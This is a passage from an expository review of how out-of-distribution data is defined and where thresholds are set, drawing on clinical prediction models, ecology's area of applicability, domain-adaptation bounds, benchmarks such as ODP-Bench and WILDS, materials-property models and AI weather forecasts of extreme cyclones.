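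They applied the method to a model that predicts deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, from seven patient characteristics and a blood test. They built the model on 1,295 patients in primary care, where its c-statistic was 0.79, and tested it on three other samples.

| Validation sample | Setting | Patients | c-statistic of membership model | c-statistic of diagnostic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
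| 1 | Primary care | 791 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 2 | Primary care | 1,028 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 3 | Secondary care | 1,756 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Debray and colleagues concluded that the first sample mainly tested reproducibility, while the other two tested transportability. A significance test would have led to a different conclusion for the first sample, because the 95% confidence interval for its membership c-statistic (0.54 to 0.59) excludes 0.5. Yet the researchers reasonably describe the two groups of patients as largely the same.

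The care setting did not reliably predict distance either. The second sample, from primary care, was slightly easier to distinguish from the original patients than the third, from secondary care.

The diagnostic model separated patients with and without clots better in the two more distant samples than in the nearest one. Debray and colleagues had expected this, because the predicted risks in those samples were more spread out, and it is easier to rank patients whose risks differ widely. The predicted risks also didn't become steadily less accurate with distance. They were systematically too high in the nearest sample, about right on average in the second, and too low in the third.

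Debray and colleagues set no cut-off between reproducibility and transportability, and they leave the final interpretation to clinical judgement. The c-statistic also depends on which variables the researchers include, and a flexible membership model can overfit and exaggerate the difference between samples. The scale is still useful without a cut-off, because it shows that the second and third samples were easier to distinguish from the original than the first was.

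### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A point beyond any of these limits is unusual relative to some reference, such as the training data, a random sample or the patients in an earlier study, but the model does not necessarily do worse there. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, where the outcome and the model's loss depend only on the first. If only the second input shifts, performance stays the same, but a natural test for harmful covariate shift still rejects its null hypothesis. If the shift is large enough, a quantile or leverage rule that includes both inputs will also place the new data outside its limit.

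*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports a case involving TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. On Adult Income, a dataset about people's earnings, the inputs shifted substantially between the original and the new data, yet accuracy went up. The paper counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy falls by more than about 4.8 percentage points, a limit based on sampling noise in 1,280 examples. With 128,000 examples, the same formula would give a limit of 0.48 points, so the threshold still depends on sample size even when it is based on the model's errors.

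The opposite mistake is also possible, because no rule that uses only the inputs can detect a pure concept shift, such as a change to stricter criteria for malignancy.

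## Can the threshold be set where the model's error starts to rise?

Researchers can measure distance on the inputs but choose the cut-off from the model's errors. A test point then counts as out-of-distribution when it is so far from the training data that the model's usual error estimate no longer holds. The most fully developed version of this idea is the area of applicability, the ecologists' method that weights inputs by their importance.

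### The area of applicability

Ecologists often train a model on field samples from a few hundred sites and use it to map a whole continent. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into Unknown Space?*, mention a global map of soil worms that covers central Africa, although none of its training samples came from there. Researchers usually estimate such a map's error by cross-validation. They divide the training data into folds, hold out one fold at a time, train on the others and average the errors on the held-out folds. Meyer and Pebesma define the area of applicability as the area where this cross-validation error applies on average.

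The dissimilarity index is the distance from a new site to the nearest training site, divided by the average distance between all pairs of training sites. Both distances are calculated after standardising each input on the training data and multiplying it by its importance to the model. Importance is estimated by shuffling the input's values and measuring how much the error rises. The index is 0 if the new site has the same inputs as a training site, and 1 if its distance to the nearest training site equals the average distance between training sites.

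Suppose a model of lymph-node slides uses cell size, with an importance of 10, and section thickness, with an importance of 2. A new slide differs from its nearest training slide by one standard deviation in cell size and three in thickness. The weighted differences are 10 and 6, so the distance is √(10² + 6²), about 11.7. If the average distance between training slides is 12, the index is 11.7/12, or about 0.97. Without the weights, thickness would have accounted for most of the distance.

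The cut-off comes from the same index computed within the training data. For each training point, Meyer and Pebesma take the distance to the nearest training point in a different fold, because cross-validation predicts each point with a model trained on the other folds. The cross-validation error therefore describes predictions made at these distances. A new site with a much higher index is farther from the training data than the points used to measure that error.

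### Choosing the cut-off from 972 simulations

Meyer and Pebesma used simulated data because they needed to know the true error everywhere to set the threshold. They built 81 artificial response variables from six climate variables across Europe. For each one, they drew three random samples at each of four sizes, from 25 to 100 sites, which gave 972 prediction tasks. They trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on each sample, with 19 climate variables as predictors, and compared its map with the true values.

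The researchers tried six cut-offs, from the 0.25 quantile of the training points' index values up to the maximum. With the 0.95 quantile, the error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average, while the error outside it was much higher. In one task, where the response ran from 0 to 1, the cut-off was an index of 0.59. The cross-validation error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the absolute error, compared with 0.62 without the importance weights.

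This gives the 0.95 quantile a better justification than it had in the rules based on inputs alone. But the criterion concerns the average error over the whole area. Suppose 95% of the sites inside have an error of 0.07 and the 5% nearest the edge have an error of 0.19. The root-mean-square error for the area is still 0.08, so it would match the cross-validation error even though the error at the edge is more than twice as large. The cut-off therefore marks how far the area can extend before the worse predictions pull the average above the cross-validation error, rather than the point where error starts to rise.

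Meyer and Pebesma qualify their recommendation in several ways. All 972 tasks share a similar design, and the response is a clear function of the inputs, so most of the error comes from gaps in the training data. The index would predict error less well in noisier problems. It also depends on how researchers express the inputs. For example, replacing rainfall with its logarithm doesn't affect a random forest's fit but can change the area greatly.

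The recommended cut-off has since changed. According to Mahoney (2023), whose software package *waywiser* implements the method, the version that Meyer and Pebesma published in 2021 uses an outlier rule, which sets the cut-off at the 75th percentile of the training values plus 1.5 times the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles). If the index values followed a normal distribution, the new rule would leave only 0.35% of the training points outside, compared with 5% under the old one. But if they followed an exponential distribution, with many small values and a long tail, it would leave out 4.8%, almost the same as before. Mahoney's implementation also rescales the data separately for each fold, which gives slightly higher index values and a slightly higher cut-off than the original software.

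### The cut-off moves with the cross-validation

The choice of folds makes a larger difference. In a second example, Meyer and Pebesma used 500 training sites in 50 tight clusters. When they assigned sites to folds at random, nearly every site had a close neighbour in another fold, so the training values of the index were low and the area was small. When they held out whole clusters, the nearest neighbour in another fold was farther away, so the area was much larger.

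| Folds | Cross-validation error | True error inside the area | Size of the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.021 | 0.024 | Smaller |
| Whole clusters | 0.039 | 0.043 | Larger |

Both areas meet the definition because the true error in each is close to the cross-validation error. A researcher can claim a small area with a low error or a large area with a higher one. The same site can therefore be inside the area for one error estimate and outside it for another, even with the same training data.

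Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models*, recommend choosing folds that resemble the intended use. Their method compares the distances from held-out sites to training sites with the distances from mapped locations to training sites, and picks the folds that minimize the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. For a map of plant species richness in South America, this raised one model's estimated error from 24.2 to 33.3 species. They also note that adding folds that force the model to predict more distant points will probably raise the cut-off, because the model has then been tested at greater distances.

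The area of applicability shows where a particular error estimate can be trusted. It doesn't supply a distance at which data become out-of-distribution for every model, and Meyer and Pebesma don't claim that it does. The error outside the area is unknown, and they point out that it may still be low.

### A bound on the test error

Learning theory offers another way to connect distance with error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove an upper limit on the error of a classifier h that has learned from one distribution, S, and then makes predictions on another, T. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

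ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The term ε_S(h) is the classifier's error on the training distribution. The distance d(S, T) depends on H, the class of rules from which the learning algorithm chose h. Any two rules in H disagree on some share of the slides at each hospital, and d(S, T) is twice the largest difference between the two hospitals' shares, over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors at the two hospitals that any single rule in H can achieve.

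To prove the bound, let h* be the rule with the lowest total error. At the second hospital, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the distance, their disagreement rate there is at most ½ d higher than at the first hospital. At the first hospital, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these up gives the bound. With a training error of 5%, a distance of 0.2 and a λ of 2%, the error at the second hospital is at most 5 + 10 + 2 = 17%.

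This distance has an advantage over total variation because it counts only differences that could affect a rule in H. In the example of the red and yellow pixel, the total variation is 1, but this distance is 0 if no rule in H uses the top-left pixel and the photographs are otherwise alike.

The bound implies a threshold. If a hospital tolerates an error of 10%, the training error is 5% and λ is 1%, then any distance up to 2 × (0.10 − 0.05 − 0.01) = 0.08 is safe. This threshold is very strict, because at a distance of 0.08 the best classifier of the relevant kind could tell the two hospitals' slides apart only 52% of the time. At larger distances, the bound no longer guarantees an acceptable error, though the actual error may still be acceptable.

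The full bound also includes a sampling term, which loosens it further. For m unlabelled slides from each hospital and a class with VC-dimension D, this term is 4√((2D log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m), where δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. A linear classifier with ten inputs has a VC-dimension of 11. With 10,000 slides from each hospital and δ = 5%, the term is about 0.60, so the bound can't guarantee an error below about 60%. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 2.2 million slides from each hospital.

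### The term that needs test labels

The other difficulty is that we can't determine λ from unlabelled slides. Suppose both hospitals have identical slides, but the second uses stricter criteria that change the diagnosis for 20% of them. The distance is 0, but any rule must be wrong about each of those slides at one hospital or the other, so λ is at least 0.2. If the second hospital used the same criteria as the first, the unlabelled slides would be the same, but λ could be 0.

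*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) proves a related bound that averages over many classifiers, but it also contains a similar term that researchers can't estimate without test labels. *BP-Triplet Net for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) replaces the missing labels with the model's own predictions, which are sometimes wrong. In the example above, they would reproduce the first hospital's criteria and make λ look like 0.

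*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes an example by Zhao and colleagues in which the distance between the inputs is small and the training error is low, but the classifier still does badly on the test distribution. The survey also reports that researchers can estimate λ consistently if they have some test labels. But they could also use those labels to estimate the test error directly. The theory explains why a small distance doesn't guarantee a low test error, but researchers can't use it to set a threshold from the distance alone.

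### Additive and multiplicative bounds

Similar bounds exist for models that predict numbers, often with the Wasserstein distance in place of d(S, T). If neither the true function nor the model changes quickly, moving a point a short way can't change the error much. If each changes by at most 1 when the input moves by 1, the average error can grow by at most twice the Wasserstein distance.

*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) argues that such bounds are informative only for small shifts. In its example, the training data are spread evenly over a box with sides of length 1, and the test data over a box with sides of length 1 + δ. The Wasserstein distance between them grows in proportion to δ√p, where p is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs and sides 10% longer, the distance is about 0.58, so the bound allows the average error to grow by about 1.15. If the output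 runs from 0 to 1, the bound rules out nothing. More training data doesn't help, because the distance stays the same even if the training error falls to zero.

Their alternative multiplies the training error by a factor instead of adding a distance to it. The factor is the largest value, over all pairs of models in a given class, of the pair's difference on the test region divided by their average difference on the training region. If the factor is small, two models that agree on the training region can't differ much on the test region.

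Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the test inputs lie between −w and w. For straight lines, the factor is √(1 + 3w²), which is 3.6 for w = 2 and 17 for w = 10. If the true relation is a straight line and a fitted line has a root-mean-square error of 0.01 in training, its error is at most 0.036 anywhere between −2 and 2, and at most 0.17 between −10 and 10. As the training error approaches zero, so does the test error, however far away the test data are. But for polynomials of degree 10, the factor at w = 2 is about 460,000, so two such polynomials can agree closely on the training data and differ greatly just beyond it.

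The multiplicative bound also requires the class to contain a model that fits the true function well on both regions. Adcock and colleagues prove that this is possible for holomorphic functions, which are extremely smooth, as long as the test region isn't too large for the function's degree of smoothness. For any test distribution within that region, the error falls steadily as the training set grows. In their experiments with a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and with simulated fluid flow, the test error also fell with more training data despite a large Wasserstein distance, though more slowly than the in-distribution error.

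Adcock and colleagues acknowledge that these guarantees are limited, because many problems lack this smoothness and the networks in their proofs are specially constructed. Their result still shows that how far a model can safely extrapolate depends on the function it is learning. Two tests with identical training and test inputs can therefore need different thresholds if one function is smoother than the other, and researchers rarely know how smooth the function is.

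### Working backwards from an unacceptable error

Instead of picking a shift and asking how much damage it could do, we can pick an unacceptable level of damage and look for the smallest shift that could cause it. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call this the stability of a system:

I_y(P) = min KL(Q‖P), over distributions Q with an average loss of at least y

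One argument is that people who run a system find it easier to say what loss they can tolerate than what size of shift to expect.

For a classifier with error rate p, the smallest shift that raises the error to a limit y makes misclassified slides more common but keeps the relative frequencies within the misclassified and correctly classified groups the same. The stability is the KL divergence of this shift, y log(y/p) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − p)). With an error rate of 5% and a limit of 10%, it is 0.021, about the same as for a shift in brightness of 0.2 standard deviations. With a limit of 20%, it is 0.14, which corresponds to about 0.53 standard deviations. Unlike λ, the stability requires labels only from the training distribution.

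If the joint distribution of slides and diagnoses has moved by less than the threshold of 0.021, the error can't have reached 10%. A larger shift doesn't necessarily raise the error to 10%, because the calculation assumes the worst possible shift of a given size. For example, a change in brightness of three standard deviations is far above the threshold but wouldn't harm a classifier that ignores brightness. If we measure the divergence on the slides alone, we may miss a change in the diagnoses, so the guarantee then holds only under covariate shift.

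The measure also can't handle shifts outside the training support, such as a new stain colour, because it uses the KL divergence. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses optimal transport, the idea behind the Wasserstein distance, to define a smallest harmful change that can include corrupted data as well as changes in the mix of subpopulations.

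High limits are hard to estimate because they depend on rare cases with high losses. If losses follow an exponential distribution, the rates that Namkoong and colleagues prove imply that halving the estimation error takes about four times as much data when the limit is twice the current average loss. It takes about 16 times as much when the limit is four times the average.

Stability is most useful for comparing models. Namkoong and colleagues trained two classifiers on data from 2015 to predict who uses healthcare. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on new data from 2015, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. The later data were equally far from the training data for both, so no distance between datasets could have predicted which model would do worse.

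Gupta and Rothenhäusler had proposed a similar measure for statistical findings in *The s-value* (2021). According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, the s-value is exp(−KL), where KL is the smallest KL divergence that would reverse the sign of an estimate. Values near 1 mean that a tiny shift is enough. Suppose a treatment improves a normally distributed outcome by 0.1 standard deviations on average. With 10,000 patients, the effect is ten standard errors from zero and therefore highly significant. Yet its s-value is 0.995, because a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in the mean would remove it.

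In medicine, the performance of existing care can serve as a natural limit. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) suggests looking for the settings in which a model performs worse than that. Its example is a model whose accuracy depends on how often doctors order tests. The paper concludes that a conventionally trained version would lose accuracy at hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively. This identifies a kind of hospital where the model may fail, which a single distance between datasets can't do.

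If diagnoses from the second hospital are available, we can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas developed tests that raise an alarm only when the error on new data exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance, and that remain valid even if we check after every new label. Suppose the original error is 5%, the tolerance is 5 points and the true error at the second hospital is 15%. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would detect this about 80% of the time with 250 diagnosed slides, and a test that allows continuous checking would need somewhat more. These tests don't measure the distance between the training and test data, so they can show that a shift has done harm but not how large the shift was.

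### Does error rise with distance?

A threshold on distance makes sense only if more distant data tend to be harder. More distant data did tend to be harder in the simulations of the area of applicability, but *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where distance is a poor guide.

The function was sin(x² + y²), which forms rings of waves around the origin. The training data were 1,200 points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, and the test points were between 2.2 and 4. Because the sine repeats, some distant points have the same value as points in the training region. At a radius of 2.8, for example, x² + y² is 7.84. Subtracting one full period, about 6.28, leaves 1.56, which corresponds to a radius of 1.25. A radius of 2.3 has no such match, even though it is right next to the training data.

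Rocha and colleagues call a test point determined if the training data and the function's periodicity together fix its value. Of the test points, 56.3% were determined. The determined points were on average 1.16 from the nearest training point, compared with 0.82 for the others, so a distance threshold would have rejected the determined points first. A search over formulas recovered the exact function from the training data and predicted the determined points' values to within rounding error.

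But the neural networks in the experiment did no better on the determined points than on the others. An ensemble of six had an average error of 4.43 on the determined points and 4.21 on the others, although the function stays between −1 and 1. For that ensemble, rejecting both groups by the distance threshold would have been correct. The experiment shows that distance doesn't determine whether a question can be answered, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks do better on distant data. The division between determined and other points also relies on periodicity alone, and the recovered formula would give correct values for the other 43.7% too.

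The direction of a shift can matter more than its size. In a related test, the correct output depended only on the distance from the origin, and one ensemble used only that distance. Its error was 0.049 in-distribution, 0.046 at angles absent from the training data, and 4.88 at new distances from the origin. A threshold that treated both kinds of shift alike would be too strict for new angles and too lenient for new distances.

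Errors also occur close to the training data. Guerin and colleagues calculated how a perfect OOD detector, which flags every item from the OOD set and none from the ordinary test set, would perform in 54 scenarios (27 test sets, each with two network designs). Even when the OOD items belonged to new classes, which the network can't label correctly, the detector would typically miss over 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on ordinary test images. With blurred or brightened images, it would also discard many correct predictions.

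### Predicting performance without labels

Researchers have also tried to predict test performance from unlabelled data, using distances and other signals such as the model's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 test sets and 1,444 trained models. For each test set, the researchers used rank correlation to measure how well a method ordered the models by performance, with 1 meaning a perfect order and −1 a reversed one. They counted a method as effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

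| Test set | Type of shift | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions | 9 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 9 |
| PACS | Artistic style | 5 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from other hospitals | 2 |
| iWildCam | Camera locations | 0 |
| CelebA | Blond men, rare in training | 0 |

One of the methods measures the Wasserstein distance between the labels a model predicts on the test data and the true labels in held-out data from the training distribution. Its rank correlation was 0.98 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.80 on Camelyon17. On Waterbirds, whose test images show waterbirds on land, it was −0.96, which means the method ranked the models almost exactly backwards. The researchers suggest that models are overconfident on such groups. In CelebA, for example, a model that has learned to associate blond hair with women confidently classifies blond men as not blond.

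These results are about how models rank on one test set, whereas setting a threshold means comparing test sets for one model. They still weaken the case for a universal cut-off. If the relation between a distance and performance can reverse from one kind of shift to another, a cut-off calibrated on blurred photographs may be useless for data from new hospitals. The size of the shift didn't explain the failures either. One method got worse as corruptions became more severe, but most methods worked on NICO++, which Yu and colleagues also describe as a strong shift.

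### When failure defines the test

Guerin and colleagues mention the option of defining OOD by performance alone, without measuring distance. A set of images is then OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user has fixed. They note that this removes the ambiguity but makes OOD a property of a model and a whole test set, not of an individual image. In one of their examples, brightening the images cut accuracy by about 13%, but the network still got more than 80% right, so whether those images are OOD depends on the threshold the user picks.

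Setting the threshold where the model's error starts to rise makes claims about generalisation circular. If a test counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) only when the model does badly on it, then the model fails OOD tests by definition and cannot generalise to them. The same test could also count as in-distribution for a better model.

Choosing test data because models fail on them causes a milder form of the problem. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs chosen because a leading model of the time misclassified them. Suppose we did the same with 10,000 ordinary held-out slides and a classifier that is right 95% of the time. We would keep the 500 slides it got wrong, and its accuracy on them would be 0% without any change of hospital, stain or patients. A second classifier that shares half of those errors would score 50%, even if it too is right on 95% of ordinary slides. The selected slides do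 follow a different distribution from the training data, so the test is OOD under the standard definition. But the second classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 50% because of how we selected the slides, so the fall can't show that the classifier is fragile.

ODP-Bench uses a similar rule for three of its datasets, including CelebA and Waterbirds. For each, the test data are the subgroup on which models performed worst in earlier experiments. This is a sensible way to study whether methods can predict failure, but it can't show how often failure occurs.

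Selection can also happen at the level of whole datasets. WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts that includes iWildCam and Camelyon17, uses a large drop in performance as one criterion for including a dataset. BOSS, the text benchmark that compares datasets by their sentence embeddings, also considers how much accuracy a model loses between its training dataset and another. These criteria are reasonable, because a robustness benchmark is of little use if every model already passes. But suppose researchers examine 100 shifts, find that 20 of them lower accuracy by more than ten points, and publish only those 20. A similar model will fail on nearly all of the published shifts, even though 80 of the original 100 did not lower accuracy that much.

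Such benchmarks can still show whether performance drops less with a new training method or a different model. WILDS also compares some results with those of models trained on data from the test distribution, which helps to separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the test. But if a benchmark's compilers chose datasets because models failed on them, its results aren't evidence that distribution shift usually causes failure, or that failure begins at the distance between its training and test data.

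Using errors to set a threshold isn't circular as long as the threshold is then applied to different data. The area of applicability meets this condition for a new site, because researchers can compute the site's index and compare it with the cut-off before anyone has measured the error there. Measuring the error later is then informative whether the model turns out to be right or wrong. The evidence for the 0.95 quantile is less independent. Meyer and Pebesma chose it because it worked best in the 972 simulations, then used the same simulations to show that errors inside the area match the cross-validation error. Because they compared only six candidate cut-offs, this probably makes the result look only slightly better than it should for tasks of the same design, but the simulations don't show how well the cut-off works for other kinds of data and models.

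## How does the definition change what can be claimed about generalisation?

Since there is no agreed threshold, researchers often leave a recognisable group out of the training data, such as one hospital or one kind of object, and as a rule of thumb call a test on that group out-of-distribution. A good score then counts as evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation. Under a different definition, the same score may show only that the model can interpolate.

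### Leaving out one element at a time

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) examined how hard such tests are. Their models use a material's composition and crystal structure to predict its formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements. The data came from three databases of calculated material properties: JARVIS (76,000 entries), the Materials Project (146,000) and OQMD (a million).

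The researchers created over 700 tests by leaving out one group of materials at a time. A group might be every material that contains magnesium, every material with an element from one row or column of the periodic table, or every crystal with a certain symmetry. The models included random forests and boosted trees, which use hand-made descriptors; ALIGNN, a network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds; and LLM-Prop, a language model that reads a text description of the crystal.

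The main score was R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the test average scores 0. On the Materials Project, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left out one element, and boosted trees did so in 68%. When the researchers left out materials by crystal symmetry instead, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for every space group, the finest of the symmetry classes.

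The "above 0.95" threshold is fairly lenient. ALIGNN scored 0.996 on a random split, so its typical errors could be 3.5 times as large on a test set with the same variance and still meet the threshold. Even so, these are good predictions for compounds of an element absent from the training data.

The worst results were for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. R² was negative for hydrogen and fluorine, so predicting the test average would have been better. But ALIGNN's errors were largely systematic. It overestimated the energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions still had correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 with the true values. The predictions might therefore still be good enough for ranking candidate materials, even though they are too inaccurate for work that needs exact energies.

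### Statistically and representationally OOD

Most of the tests were easy because an element missing from the training data can still resemble the training elements when the model describes elements by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table. Li and colleagues made a small dataset of about 1,200 structures containing only the six elements from chromium to copper. When they left out one of the six, boosted trees scored between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 on a random split. The other five elements have properties similar to those of the missing one, so the trees could interpolate.

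LLM-Prop did worst in most of the tests that left out an element, although it did well on random splits. The researchers suggest this is because a language model treats each element's symbol as a separate token, with no built-in indication that iron resembles cobalt. The same compounds can therefore be close to the training data in one representation and far from it in another.

Crystal symmetry is also a poor guide to novelty. A slight stretch turns a cubic crystal into a tetragonal one, so a training set with no cubic crystals may still contain near copies of them.

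Li and colleagues therefore distinguish two senses of OOD. A test set is statistically OOD if one or more attributes are distributed differently than in the training set. All the tests described so far meet this condition. A test set is representationally OOD if its data lie outside the region that the training data occupy in the model's high-dimensional representation.

To find that region, they reduced the trained network's internal features (or, for the trees, the descriptors) to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then estimated the density of the training data at each test point and counted the point as representationally OOD if the density was below 0.001.

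| Left out of training | Database | Share of test data inside the training region |
|---|---|---|
| Structures with five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |
| Elements in the fifth row of the periodic table | Materials Project | 93% |
| Magnesium | JARVIS | 76% |
| Oxygen | JARVIS | 13% |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | 13% |

(The figure for the fifth row uses the trees' descriptors, and the others use ALIGNN's features.)

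The method also separated easy from hard items within a test. For oxygen, R² was above 0.9 for some of the compounds inside the region and close to 0 for those outside. A single score for "generalisation to oxygen" averages over these two results.

### Was the five-element result emergent?

The first row of the table concerns a disputed claim. Merchant and colleagues trained networks on structures with up to four elements and presented the networks' success on structures with five or more as an emergent capability of deep learning. Critics replied that this success was to be expected, because the interactions in a material with many elements can be inferred from materials with fewer.

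If 92% of the test structures lie inside the training region, the result mostly reflects interpolation. Any evidence of extrapolation would have to come from the other 8%.

Other evidence against the claim doesn't depend on the density cut-off. Boosted trees can also succeed on the test, so the capability isn't special to deep networks. A tree's prediction stays constant beyond its outermost split, so trees can't follow a trend past the range of their training data, and their success suggests that the test doesn't require this. ALIGNN's error on the test fell steadily as the training set grew, whereas one would expect an emergent ability to produce a sudden drop at some training-set size. The error was even lower than on an ordinary held-out set.

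More training data affected distant tests differently, sometimes increasing the error. When Li and colleagues raised the number of training structures from 100 to 100,000, ALIGNN's errors on fluorine compounds got worse. On OQMD, its average error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million. Its errors were centred near zero with the smaller set, but with the larger one it consistently overestimated the energies, perhaps because it had learned regularities that hold only for compounds without hydrogen.

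Longer training had a similar effect. In the fluorine test on JARVIS, the boosted trees' error on fluorine compounds fell for about 20 rounds and then rose, while their error on other compounds kept falling.

Li and colleagues conclude that the benefits of larger datasets for OOD generalisation may be overstated. More data often helps if every statistically OOD test counts, but it helps little or does harm if only the representationally OOD tests count. However, the researchers chose the models' settings on random splits, and other settings might have limited the harm on distant tests.

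### How far to trust the map

The distinction between the two senses of OOD is useful, but the procedure for drawing the boundary has several weaknesses.

UMAP is designed to preserve neighbourhoods and distorts distances, so the gap between two clusters on the map is a poor guide to the gap between them in the original features. A test item inside the region on the map may also lie outside it in the original features, as with the corners of the cube.

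The cut-off of 0.001 is also a choice, and its effect depends on the scale of the map. If the training points are spread evenly over a square with sides of 20 units, their density is 1/400, or 0.0025, and everything in the square counts as in-distribution. Doubling the scale of the map lowers the density to about 0.0006, so even the training points count as OOD, although the materials have not changed. Setting the cut-off at a quantile of the training densities would avoid this problem, but someone would still have to choose the quantile.

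The features come from the tested network, so a compound may also fall inside the training region only because those features don't capture what is unusual about it.

Finally, density is only loosely related to error. In the test that left out the fifth row, the average error tended to fall as density rose, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that individual compounds varied widely. The map can help explain why one test is harder than another on average, but it is much less reliable for deciding whether to trust a single prediction.

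### A routine update that was harder than a missing element

A test can also be hard without leaving out any recognisable group. Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022), in *A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction*, took an ALIGNN model trained on the 2018 version of the Materials Project and applied it to alloys that had entered the database by 2021. The model's average error on held-out 2018 data was 0.022 electronvolts per atom. On the new alloys it was 0.297, over 13 times as large, and R² was only 0.19. (The first figure covers all kinds of materials and the second only alloys of 34 metals, so the populations differ as well as the dates.)

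Predictions for next year's entries in a database were often harder here than predictions for an element absent from the training data, the reverse of what many people would expect. Counting the training examples in each symmetry group didn't identify the hard cases either. One group had 4 alloys in the training data and 1,045 in the test data, and the model's predictions for the test alloys were reasonably good.

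### Storms that are new to a region or to the world

In weather forecasting, whether a model can be said to generalise can depend on how wide an area counts as the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network can forecast storms stronger than any it has trained on. "Gray swans" are physically possible events that are absent from the record.

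They used FourCastNet, a network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and then feeds its prediction back in to forecast further ahead. The training data covered 1979 to 2015. In one version, the researchers removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. The removed moments made up a quarter of the data. In a second version, they removed such moments only if the low pressure was in the Western Pacific, and in a third, only if it was in the North Atlantic. As a control, they removed a quarter of the data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each of these four sets and five on the full data, 25 in all.

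The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Forecasts from the networks trained without strong tropical storms barely went below 980 hPa, and if a storm was already strong when the forecast began, these networks predicted that it would weaken. The control networks did about as well as those trained on the full data, so the smaller amount of data can't explain these errors.

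The networks whose training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean basin did much better on Category 5 storms in that basin. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, their forecasts were about as good as those of networks trained on the full dataset. The table shows how three definitions of OOD generalisation classify the tests.

| A test storm is OOD if the training data have | No strong storms in the tropics | No strong storms in the Western Pacific |
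|---|---|---|
| no pressure this low anywhere in the world | Not OOD | Not OOD |
| no tropical storm this strong in any basin | OOD | Not OOD |
| no tropical storm this strong in the same basin | OOD | OOD |
| **Forecasts of the test storms** | **Poor** | **Partly successful** |

Under the third definition, FourCastNet fails one OOD test and partly passes another. Under the second, it fails the only OOD test. Under the first, the test it fails is in-distribution, because the training data still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure.

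The first definition is the least helpful because it considers only pressure. In the tropics, winds get stronger as pressure falls, while in the middle latitudes low pressure often comes with weak winds. A Category 5 cyclone's low pressure and strong winds are therefore a new combination for a network that has seen low pressure only outside the tropics, much like the large cells and small nuclei in the slide. Sun and colleagues conclude that researchers should check whether dynamically similar events have occurred anywhere in the world, rather than compare one variable with local records.

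The choice between the second and third definitions depends on the question. The third suits an Atlantic forecaster who wants to know about storms without local precedent. A researcher who wants to know whether a network can extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones needs the second.

Researchers also have to say in what way an event is extreme. The networks trained without strong tropical storms predicted the paths of the test storms about as well as the other networks. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) criticises an earlier claim that Pangu-Weather, another AI model, could handle extreme cyclones, because the two storms offered as evidence were extreme mainly in intensity, not in their paths. Overall, Pangu-Weather predicted paths better than conventional models, but it did worse than them on rare storms that turned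 suddenly.

FourCastNet is an older model, and Sun and colleagues only conjecture that newer ones share its limits. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three recent AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use improved on a leading physics-based system by more near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the strong storms had not been removed from the models' training data.

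### A proof about a limit

Researchers sometimes try to prove that their test is OOD. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) train agents that adapt to a new task by using a record of their earlier attempts, without changing the network's weights. In one environment, an agent starts at the centre of a 9 × 9 grid and has to find a goal while avoiding 25 obstacles it cannot see.

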